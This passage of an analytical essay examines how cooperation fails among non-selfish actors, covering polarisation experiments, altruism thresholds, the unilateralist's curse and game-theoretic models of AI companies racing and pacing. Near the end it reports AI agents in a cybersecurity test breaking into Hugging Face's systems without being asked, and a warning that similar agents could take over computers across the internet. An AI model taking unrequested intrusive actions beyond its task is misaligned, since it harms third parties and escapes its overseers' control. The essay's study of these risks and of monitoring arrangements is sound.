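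The same mistake turns up in very different countries. *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), by Kai Ruggeri and a large international team, repeated an American experiment with 10,207 people in 26 countries. Participants read about a proposal by their own side that could disadvantage the other side, and estimated how the other side would feel about it. The team adapted the proposals to local politics, using changes to voting districts in Canada, for example, and changes to water charges in Sudan (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, *Political Polarization*). People overestimated how negatively their opponents felt. When the researchers told them how their opponents actually felt, they became less likely to think their opponents acted from bad motives.

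A larger experiment compared many remedies at once. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 Americans. Each outcome ran from 0 to 100:

| | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction |
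|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points |

Animosity fell most when people saw likeable individuals from the other party or thought about an identity both sides shared, such as being American. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when people learned that their opponents valued democracy more than they had assumed. Someone who expects the other side to cheat has a reason to cheat first, which is the same logic as in the trust game.

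Voelkel and colleagues found that partisan animosity is easier to change than one might expect of a fixed trait, though they weren't looking for a single online exposure that would change people permanently. Making people like each other isn't enough, however, because most of the treatments that reduced animosity had no significant effect on support for undemocratic practices.

### Is this selfishness?

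Political conflict doesn't seem to come mainly from selfishness. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed surveys and found that people's political opinions mostly don't follow their self-interest. White parents whose own children faced busing to desegregated schools opposed it about as much as other white people did. Unemployed people were only slightly more supportive of government job guarantees than others were. Party loyalty, ideology and racial prejudice predicted opinions much better. Self-interest mattered more when the stakes were large and obvious, as when Californian homeowners strongly supported the property tax cut of 1978.

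Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that this kind of research understates self-interest. Many of the studies hold party and ideology constant when measuring the effect of self-interest, but a rich person may be a Republican partly because of taxes. Weeden and Kurzban also count interests that aren't financial, such as a gay person's interest in laws against discrimination. Their objection is fair, and it leaves only the narrower claim that immediate financial self-interest predicts little.

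That should be true even of selfish people, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election that they risk little by voting on principle or out of a grudge.

Experiments with money show how these grudges affect people's choices. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) let German party supporters and football fans spend their own money to help their group, with or without harming a rival group. Most were reluctant to harm their rivals unless they saw them as immoral. Rachel Gershon and Ariel Fridman (2022) asked Americans to choose between taking money from a cause on their own side and giving money to one on the other side. Most preferred to take from their own side. In a version with real money, they were willing to take more than three times as much from their own side as they refused to give to the other. A selfish person wouldn't have cared which option they chose, because none of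 the money was theirs.

Greater concern for others may even make polarisation worse. In *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* (2020), Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland found that Americans who scored higher on a standard measure of empathy were more polarised in their feelings about the parties. People tend to empathise with their own side first, and someone who feels for the victims of a policy may hate the people who voted for it. Greater concern for others would therefore not solve this problem unless it extended to opponents too.

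Trends in polarisation are also evidence against blaming human nature. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tracked affective polarisation in 12 rich countries over four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Changes in how selfish people are presumably don't explain these differences.

### Who gains from hostility

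Hostility can benefit the people who compete for the votes and attention of ordinary partisans, even if it does little for the partisans themselves. In *Insecure Majorities* (2016), the political scientist Frances Lee argues that American parties cooperate less when either could win control of Congress at the next election. A successful law makes the party in power look competent, so the opposition has a reason to block it.

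An exaggerated view of one's political opponents can block a deal just as ambition can. Suppose a climate deal is worth $10 billion to the country but raises the president's party's chance of winning the next election by two percentage points. An opposition leader who cares only about office will refuse it, but one who cares only about the country might refuse too, if they think four more years of the other party would cost the country $1 trillion. The two-point increase would then have an expected cost of $20 billion, which is more than the deal is worth. If the true cost of those four years is $200 billion, the expected cost is only $4 billion and the leader should accept.

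Social media companies sell advertising, so they gain when people keep scrolling. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American politicians and news outlets. Each word referring to the other side raised the odds that someone would share a post by 67%. A ranking system that promotes whatever people share will tend to promote posts about the other side, even if nobody at the company wants a more divided country. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's algorithm showed users more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

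For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to score posts for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and up other people's, without any help from X. Those who saw less hostility warmed towards the other party by about two degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, and those who saw more cooled by about as much. Affective polarisation in the United States normally takes roughly three years to change by two degrees.

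This is a clean test of whether rules matter, because similar people felt differently about their opponents after a change in software. But the effect is small relative to the gap, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last or grow. Earlier experiments found less. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election and detected no significant change in polarisation. But a chronological feed is a blunter change, and it gave those users more political posts overall. Boxell's figures also limit how much polarisation we can blame on the internet, since people in the countries where polarisation fell were using it too.

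### What polarisation does to climate and AI policy

American climate politics shows what can happen when an issue becomes tied to party identity. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The country's largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed Congress without a Republican vote, and three years later Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits without a Democratic vote. A company planning a factory that will run for 20 years can't rely on a subsidy that may last only until the next election, and foreign governments can't rely on American promises that depend on that subsidy.

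Party labels alone can change how much people support a policy. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) described climate policies to Americans and varied which party had proposed them. Both Democrats and Republicans supported a policy more when their own party had proposed it, and they overestimated how much other people would do the same.

But the effect of dislike is hard to isolate. The fossil fuel companies that lobbied against the Waxman–Markey bill would have opposed it even if Democrats and Republicans had disliked each other less, and many Republicans object to large government programmes whoever proposes them. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) reduced affective polarisation in experiments and found no resulting change in how loyally people voted for their party or how firmly they supported democratic norms. Polarisation also doesn't block all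 climate legislation. Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess found that Republican-controlled governments passed nearly a third of the climate and clean energy bills that American states enacted between 2015 and 2020.

Republicans and Democrats in the United States still have similar views on AI. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development. They differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54% of Republicans did, but only 36% of Democrats, perhaps because a Republican was president.

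Many of the arguments in Washington have also divided members of the same party. Most House Republicans voted for the ban on enforcing state AI laws, but 17 Republican governors then wrote to Congress to oppose it, and the Senate later rejected it. So partisan hatred is a poor explanation for why there is still no national AI law, and lobbying and voters' other priorities explain more.

That could change, as it did with climate. From January, Democrats will control both houses of Congress while Donald Trump remains president. A national AI law will need his signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. With a presidential election in 2028, each party may be reluctant to let the other take credit for such a law.

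## How cooperation fails among people who are not selfish

Partisan hostility can survive, and even grow, among people with plenty of empathy. Free-riding is different, because enough concern for others would end it. In the public goods game, a player who puts in one token loses 1 − *m* and gives *m* to each of the other *n* − 1 players. If *w* is again the weight they give to other people's gains (their altruism weight), they will contribute when

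*w* > (1 − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

With four players and *m* at 0.4, *w* has to be above 0.5. The threshold falls as more people share the benefit, and in a group of 40 with the same *m* it is only about 0.04. In the earlier example of the dirty lake, a town that builds a filter loses $7 million and benefits the other nine towns by $27 million in total, so a weight of 0.26 is enough. The threshold for climate change looks similar. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs someone $50 and spares the world $200 of damage, they will do it if their weight is above about 0.25.

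The strongest support for the selfishness thesis in game theory is that people above the threshold contribute regardless of what others do, so they don't need fines, inspectors or trust in each other. If everyone's weight were 1, people would avoid every tonne worth avoiding.

A weight of 0.25 is a lot to ask, though. Economists often assume that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. On that assumption, a person who gave every stranger's well-being a quarter of the weight of their own would give money to the poor until they were only four times as rich as the recipients, which hardly anyone does. Still, the formula shows that free-riding would disappear if people cared enough. Some other failures would remain even if everyone's weight were 1.

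### Two altruists in a race

Imagine two AI developers, both run by people who care about everyone equally and want nothing for themselves. Each thinks its own system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's would have a 30% chance. The true figure is 20% for each. Racing forces whoever wins to cut corners, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk.

| | Risk as each developer sees it | True risk |
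|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the other developer | 30% | 20% |
| Race, with an even chance of winning | 25% | 25% |

The 25% in the middle column is the average of 10% and 30%, plus the 5 points that racing adds. Racing looks safer to both developers, so both race, and the true risk rises from 20% to 25%. In general, a developer like this will race if its chance of winning times the gap it sees between the two risks is greater than the risk that racing adds. Here, half of 20 points is 10 points, which is more than 5.

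Making the developers care more wouldn't help. Suppose racing also costs each of them an unrecoverable $10 billion. A greedy developer would stay out, but an altruistic one would pay if it believed it was reducing the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and it would pay more the worse it expected the catastrophe to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result in a formal model of the race to build highly capable AI. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so its size cancels out of their calculations and they race however large it is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes roughly half of the extra risk from racing to the contest for leadership, which altruists might also enter if each thought it would be the safest leader.

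People have founded real AI companies on similar reasoning. In 2015, before they helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly going to happen anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing that powerful AI would arrive with or without safety-minded companies among the leaders, so such companies ought to be there. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and also promised a safer approach. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

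These founders also stood to gain money and fame, which can make it easier to believe that you are the careful one. But a developer can rate itself as safer without being vain, because it sees its own precautions every day and knows little about anyone else's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also points out that even people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

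The two developers in the example would both prefer a coin toss to a race. If the winner builds the system alone and without hurrying, each developer expects a risk of 20% before the toss, the average of 10% if it wins and 30% if it loses. They expect a risk of 25% if they race. But the loser then believes that the risk is 30% if it keeps its word and 25% if it races anyway, so a conscientious loser might feel obliged to cheat. The developers therefore need a way to enforce the agreement, or a test they both trust that would show them their systems are equally dangerous.

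### When one mistake is enough

In the race, each developer misjudged the other. Well-meaning people can also do harm when they have no rivals, if any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from Europe, thinking they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

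Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that *N* people each have the power to start some project, and that each will do so only if they think it would be good for the world. The project is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of misjudging it. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

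1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly going ahead with the project, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five people and 88% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or even biased towards action, since their errors are as likely to make the project look worse as better. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic person favours it, even if the average opinion is accurate.

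The same five people would do much better under a different rule:

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each of the five alone | 41% |
| One of them, chosen in advance | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person, would remove the bias towards action. The figures are based on the assumption that people make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together. Acting alone is then less dangerous than the table shows, and a vote protects less against mistakes.

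Scientists face this problem when they decide whether to publish something dangerous, because nobody can take it back. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published an explanation because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Every government that knew the design had decided to keep it secret. An AI company that releases the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone run it, is in a similar position. Other companies may have decided against releasing theirs, but that doesn't protect anyone if one company disagrees.

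The problem also works in reverse when everyone has a veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Even if all five cared only about the world, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a good resolution was harmful, at least one would block it 41% of the time. In practice, some vetoes clearly serve national interests. But a treaty that needs everyone's approval can fail because of one honest mistake, and the risk grows with the number of countries.

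Altruists who disagree may not be able to settle the matter by talking. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because people start from different assumptions and often can't share everything they know. When the dispute is over whether to reveal dangerous information, sharing that information may itself cause the harm.

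Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by asking how good the project would probably be if everyone else had looked at it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the project looks good at all. With two people, each should go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is above zero by about half a typical error, and with four people, by a whole typical error. An entirely unselfish person can still lack the humility or the knowledge of statistics that this takes.

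Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is an obvious objection to telling people to conform. The papers exposed what American officials had privately thought about the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember lone heroes better than lone fools, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past were often too obedient, so some excess of independent action did good. Including outsiders is a bit convenient as an answer, since anyone can imagine an electorate that agrees with them. The objection is strongest when secrecy protects the people keeping the secret, and much weaker when a leak would help someone build a weapon.

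Good motives can be enough if people recognise the problem early. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing. But the biologists were a fairly small community, and they only had to wait several months.

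### Would angels need a government?

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) disputes James Madison's claim that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He imagines people who always sincerely try to do what is right but who, like us, have limited knowledge and different moral views. They wouldn't steal or free-ride, but they would still have serious disputes. Someone who thinks animal experiments are torture won't feel better about them if a laboratory agrees to do half as many. Two people who both want the best for everyone can also disagree about how fast to develop AI, because one is thinking of patients who will die waiting for a cure and the other of the risk of extinction.

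Kavka considers whether such people could settle their disputes by compromise. He thinks compromisers would be vulnerable to "uncompromisers", who settle only on their own terms and so get their way whenever they meet a compromiser. If people tend to copy whatever works, more of them will become uncompromising, until they are stuck in disputes that nobody can settle. Each refuses to give way on what they think morality requires, so they aren't acting selfishly. A government breaks the deadlock because it can make everyone obey a settlement. Each side can then accept the parts it dislikes, knowing that it will get the parts it wants.

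A few uncompromisers don't always lead to a whole society of them. In the standard model of such contests, uncompromisers take over if the harm from fighting is smaller than the value of what they are fighting over. If the harm is greater, they do badly whenever they meet each other, and some compromisers survive. Kavka also allows for "avengers", who compromise except with people who have refused to compromise with them, and thinks that such a population might alternate between avengers and uncompromisers over a very long time. His argument is therefore strongest for disputes in which people see the stakes as enormous, as they do in many disputes about AI.

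Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, defend Madison's claim that angels would need no government. They picture friends on a camping trip who share food and chores with nobody in charge. Someone proposes guards with sharp sticks only after the campers start to distrust one another. Brennan and Freiman think people who refuse to compromise aren't really morally perfect, and that creating a state would give such people something even more valuable to fight over. They argue that good people could take disputes to a private arbitrator, as baseball players and their teams do over salaries. Kavka had anticipated this argument, saying that people who rank some other value above keeping a promise will ignore the arbitrator when that value is at stake, and that forcing them to obey amounts to government.

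Brennan and Freiman also have a way to reassure conditional cooperators. The organiser of a $100,000 project could ask 1,000 people for $100 each, and promise that if too few sign up, everyone who did will get their $100 back plus a $10 bonus. Anyone who signs up then gains $10 if the project fails, and also benefits if it succeeds, as long as the project is worth more than $100 to them. A selfish person might still hold back in the hope that others will reach the target without them, but Brennan and Freiman reply that good people wouldn't want to do that.

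They also think that if everyone were just, everyone would soon notice. That seems too optimistic, given how far people in the 125-country survey underestimated their compatriots' stated willingness to pay for climate action.

Even people who agree about what is right may need someone to choose between equally good rules. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, provided they all choose the same one. Anna Lukina traces this idea to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and the modern legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who both thought that a society of morally perfect beings would still need law to coordinate. AI companies might need a common safety test for the same reason. Several tests might be about equally good, but if each company picks its own, nobody can compare the results. This is a milder point than Kavka's. Nobody has a reason to break such a rule once it exists,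 so it may not need enforcement.

Kavka wrote about individuals within one society. If he is right, the problem is worse between countries, because nearly two hundred governments could all be sincere and still have nobody to settle their disagreements.

### Unselfish people and selfish nations

Altruists usually care more about some people than others. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that patriotism turns people's generosity into national egoism. Being loyal to a nation means looking beyond one's own interests and those of one's family or town, so it attracts people's best impulses. They then become so devoted that they stop judging what the nation does, which leaves it free to use its power without moral restraint. Niebuhr concluded that "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations". David Bromwich, in *The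 Self-Deceptions of Empire*, reads this as a lament rather than an excuse for nations to behave badly. He also highlights Niebuhr's phrase "vicarious selfishness", which describes people who would be ashamed to grab something for themselves but are proud to grab it for their country.

A hypothetical carbon tax shows how cooperation can fail without selfishness. A minister values every compatriot's dollar as much as their own, but a foreigner's dollar at only ten cents. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the country $50 and prevents $2 of damage at home and $198 abroad. The minister values these benefits at $2 + $19.80, or $21.80, which is less than the cost, and so rejects the tax. The minister may be willing to die for the country and still refuse. Caring more about compatriots would strengthen the refusal, because compatriots pay the $50. The minister would agree only if they valued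 a foreigner's dollar at more than about 24 cents.

Altruism and hostility towards outsiders may even have evolved together. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 adults. People could be altruistic or not, and "parochial" (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists helped their own group even though it left them worse off. Tolerant people, unlike parochial people, gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups. Only people who were both altruistic and parochial fought, because fighting meant risking death for the group. In each war, 14% of the fighters died, and the winners' children replaced the losers' dead.

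Neither trait could spread by itself. Altruists lost out to group members who took the benefits and paid nothing, and parochial people lost the gains from trade. But groups with many parochial altruists won wars, so the two traits could spread together. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type | Tolerant and selfish | Parochial and altruistic |
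| Parochial altruists | 4% | about 67% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | about 75% |

The peaceful world was therefore the one full of selfish people. In the warlike world, most fighters would have left more descendants if they had stopped fighting, even counting their share of the gains from victory, so they weren't fighting out of self-interest.

Choi and Bowles model how altruism and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together, but they don't claim that this happened. They say that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, and that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. Altruists in the model care only about their own group, so it can't show what would happen if people's concern were broader.

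Experiments suggest that most people today favour their compatriots, but only slightly. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player started with 10 units and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. The partner was someone from the same country, someone from another country, or someone whose nationality the player didn't know. Players gave an average of about 41% of their units. They gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. In the other three, it could have been due to chance.

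The overall effect was 0.22 standard deviations. About 56% of the time, a person with a compatriot as a partner will be more generous than a person without one, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference. People in countries with stronger rule of law showed about as much favouritism as people elsewhere. People also favoured compatriots as much in private as when they expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym, so they were probably not just protecting their reputation.

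Two things make it harder to draw conclusions about treaties. Most players were dividing imaginary money, although real payments made no significant difference in the three countries where Romano and colleagues tested them. Players also expected compatriots to give more, so some of their apparent loyalty may be trust. Still, small differences in concern can have large effects. A player in this game should give everything if their altruism weight is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Someone with a weight of 0.55 for compatriots and 0.45 for foreigners would therefore give everything to compatriots and nothing to foreigners.

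Favouritism also varies far more between people in the same country than between countries. A follow-up, *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, found that people who identified strongly with humanity cooperated more and treated compatriots and foreigners more alike. They may have been more cooperative to begin with, so this doesn't show that teaching people to think globally would have the same effect.

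Defenders of the selfishness thesis can reply that all this is selfishness on a larger scale. If selfishness means caring little about what happens to others, a nation that ignores foreigners is selfish, however generous its citizens are to each other. This is a fair description of group loyalty. The minister would accept the carbon policy if they cared more about foreigners, so this failure passes the motive test.

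But the reply changes which remedies follow from the thesis. The usual cure for selfishness is telling people to put their community before themselves, and here that could make things worse, because the minister needs to care about more people rather than sacrifice more. Personal penalties may also do little to deter someone who would gladly suffer for their country. And calling a soldier selfish for dying to protect others uses the word for something very different from the greed Speth had in mind.

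The reply also doesn't cover the other failures. The two AI developers, the five people deciding about a harmful project and Kavka's angels don't favour any group, and they would fail even if they loved all of humanity equally. They lack accurate information about each other and a way to make joint decisions that everyone will keep to. Real AI companies lack these too, and they must also satisfy investors.

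## Racing between AI companies

The two altruists in the earlier example raced because each thought the other was more dangerous. Companies can also race because precautions take time and the first to finish may get most of the reward.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

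The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers losing as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can win by lowering its own to just under *s* − *d*. It gains by doing so if

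*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *d*/*e*. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, at which the chance of disaster is 60%.

A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, even its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, so it cuts fewer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of *n* such teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams, the average chance of disaster is:

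| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but two teams that know they are close give up nearly all their precautions, and on average the second effect is larger. Extra competitors also raise the risk. In the model, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams, enmity at 1 and no information.

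Concern for the victims helps a lot in this model, because enmity measures how bad a team considers losing relative to a disaster. If two teams with enmity at 1 came to see a disaster as ten times worse, without caring any more about winning, their enmity would fall to 0.1 and the risk with full information would drop from 67% to 10%. Unlike the altruists who distrusted each other, these teams agree about how dangerous each of them is.

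*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues, also analyses how wanting to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. But in both models, each team decides only once and can't respond to what the others do.

### Two companies that care only about profit

Real companies can watch their rivals and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that want only profit would slow down without a government making them.

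Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which raises the level of capability that developers can handle safely. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow the further the company exceeds it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If a company is already above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up.

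Progress raises a company's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06. If both companies race, each one's profits grow by *α* − *β*, or 4% a year. If both pace, meaning that they advance together at the speed of safety research, profits grow by 2% a year. Pacing therefore costs each company two percentage points of growth but removes the risk. It is the better choice for both once the yearly risk of disaster reaches

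(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 2%.

Fudenberg and Koh call this yearly risk the effective hazard. If the risk changes during a race, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

Two profit-maximising companies may keep racing even after the hazard passes 2%. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, or five points of growth, and gets three of them back only if its rival slows down too. Slowing alone also adds little safety, because the danger depends on the more advanced company, which will soon be the rival. If the rival always races, slowing down is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 5%.

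| Yearly hazard | What the companies can settle into | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only | Both earn more by racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing | Each does best by matching the other |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Slowing pays even against a rival that races |

In the middle range, the companies are in a trust game, so even selfish ones could sincerely offer to slow down if the others did. If both companies expect a race, one that slows down alone will be worse off, though perhaps only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

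When the hazard is below 2% a year, the companies have no cooperation problem. Racing makes both of them richer, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. Everyone else bears the risk, which at a hazard of 1.5% a year is about a 14% chance of disaster over ten years. The case for blaming self-interest is strongest here. Making companies pay damages afterwards wouldn't deter them much, because a disaster that ends a company leaves nobody to pay. A rule would have to apply before any disaster, for example by limiting how far companies can go beyond what safety research supports.

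Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm to everyone else, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took any of it into account. Their equations can be used to estimate roughly how much easier. Suppose each company would be worth $1 trillion if both paced, investors want a 10% return, and a disaster would cost the rest of the world $100 trillion, an amount that grows with the companies' profits. A company with an altruism weight of 0.09 would count that harm as $9 trillion, nine times the loss of its own business. The 2% cutoff would fall to 0.2%, and the 5% cutoff to about 0.4%. At a hazard of 1%, selfish companies would race, but these slightly altruistic ones would have a reason to slow down even if a rival raced.

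That condition is much less demanding than the two thirds in the original prisoner's dilemma. But it works only if both companies agree about the hazard, and the two altruists in the earlier race disagreed about it.

In other results, companies are more likely to pace when the danger is greater, so AI that seems fairly safe gives them a reason to race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't always prevent a race. If capability is already far enough above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety research would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

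### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell to the public. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that secretly races for a year while its rival develops at half speed gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. Even after the rival finds out and starts racing, the company that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster happens.

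On the figures above, if the hazard is between 2% and 5%, the companies can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. The limit is about 4.8 years at a hazard of 3%, but only about five months at 2.1%. Below 2%, pacing fails even with a very short delay. Above 5%, they can keep pacing however long the delay is, because racing wouldn't be worth it even if it went undetected.

This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but the companies in the two models can do different things with it. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and then make one final choice, so they cut corners when the lead is narrow. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond if one of them cheats, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. An inspector could perhaps provide most of the benefit by reporting whether each company is keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing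 exactly who is ahead.

One way to do this is to embed evaluators in AI companies, as Amodei wants, with roughly the access of an employee, so that they can see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an independent group that tests AI models, as a possible example. But evaluators can sustain pacing only if rivals hear about a violation soon enough to react. An evaluator who reports only to the company's own board may make its AI safer but doesn't reassure its competitors.

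### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

Competitive pressure is visible in AI companies' policies. In April 2025, OpenAI stated in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, partly because it thought stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued.

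In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. By September, 1,386 employees had signed it. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Like Chris Olah, they had a reason to blame the situation rather than themselves, but many AI employees own shares in their companies and could lose money in a slowdown.

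The same month, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents took part.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. He thinks the damage was small only because the agents weren't very capable, and that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

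1. Every leading company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on what others do.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed the same day. Conscience may explain this, but the incident could also have persuaded purely selfish executives that the hazard was higher than they had thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher perceived hazard can by itself move companies from the range where they can only race into the range where pacing is possible.

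Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

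- monitoring of its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

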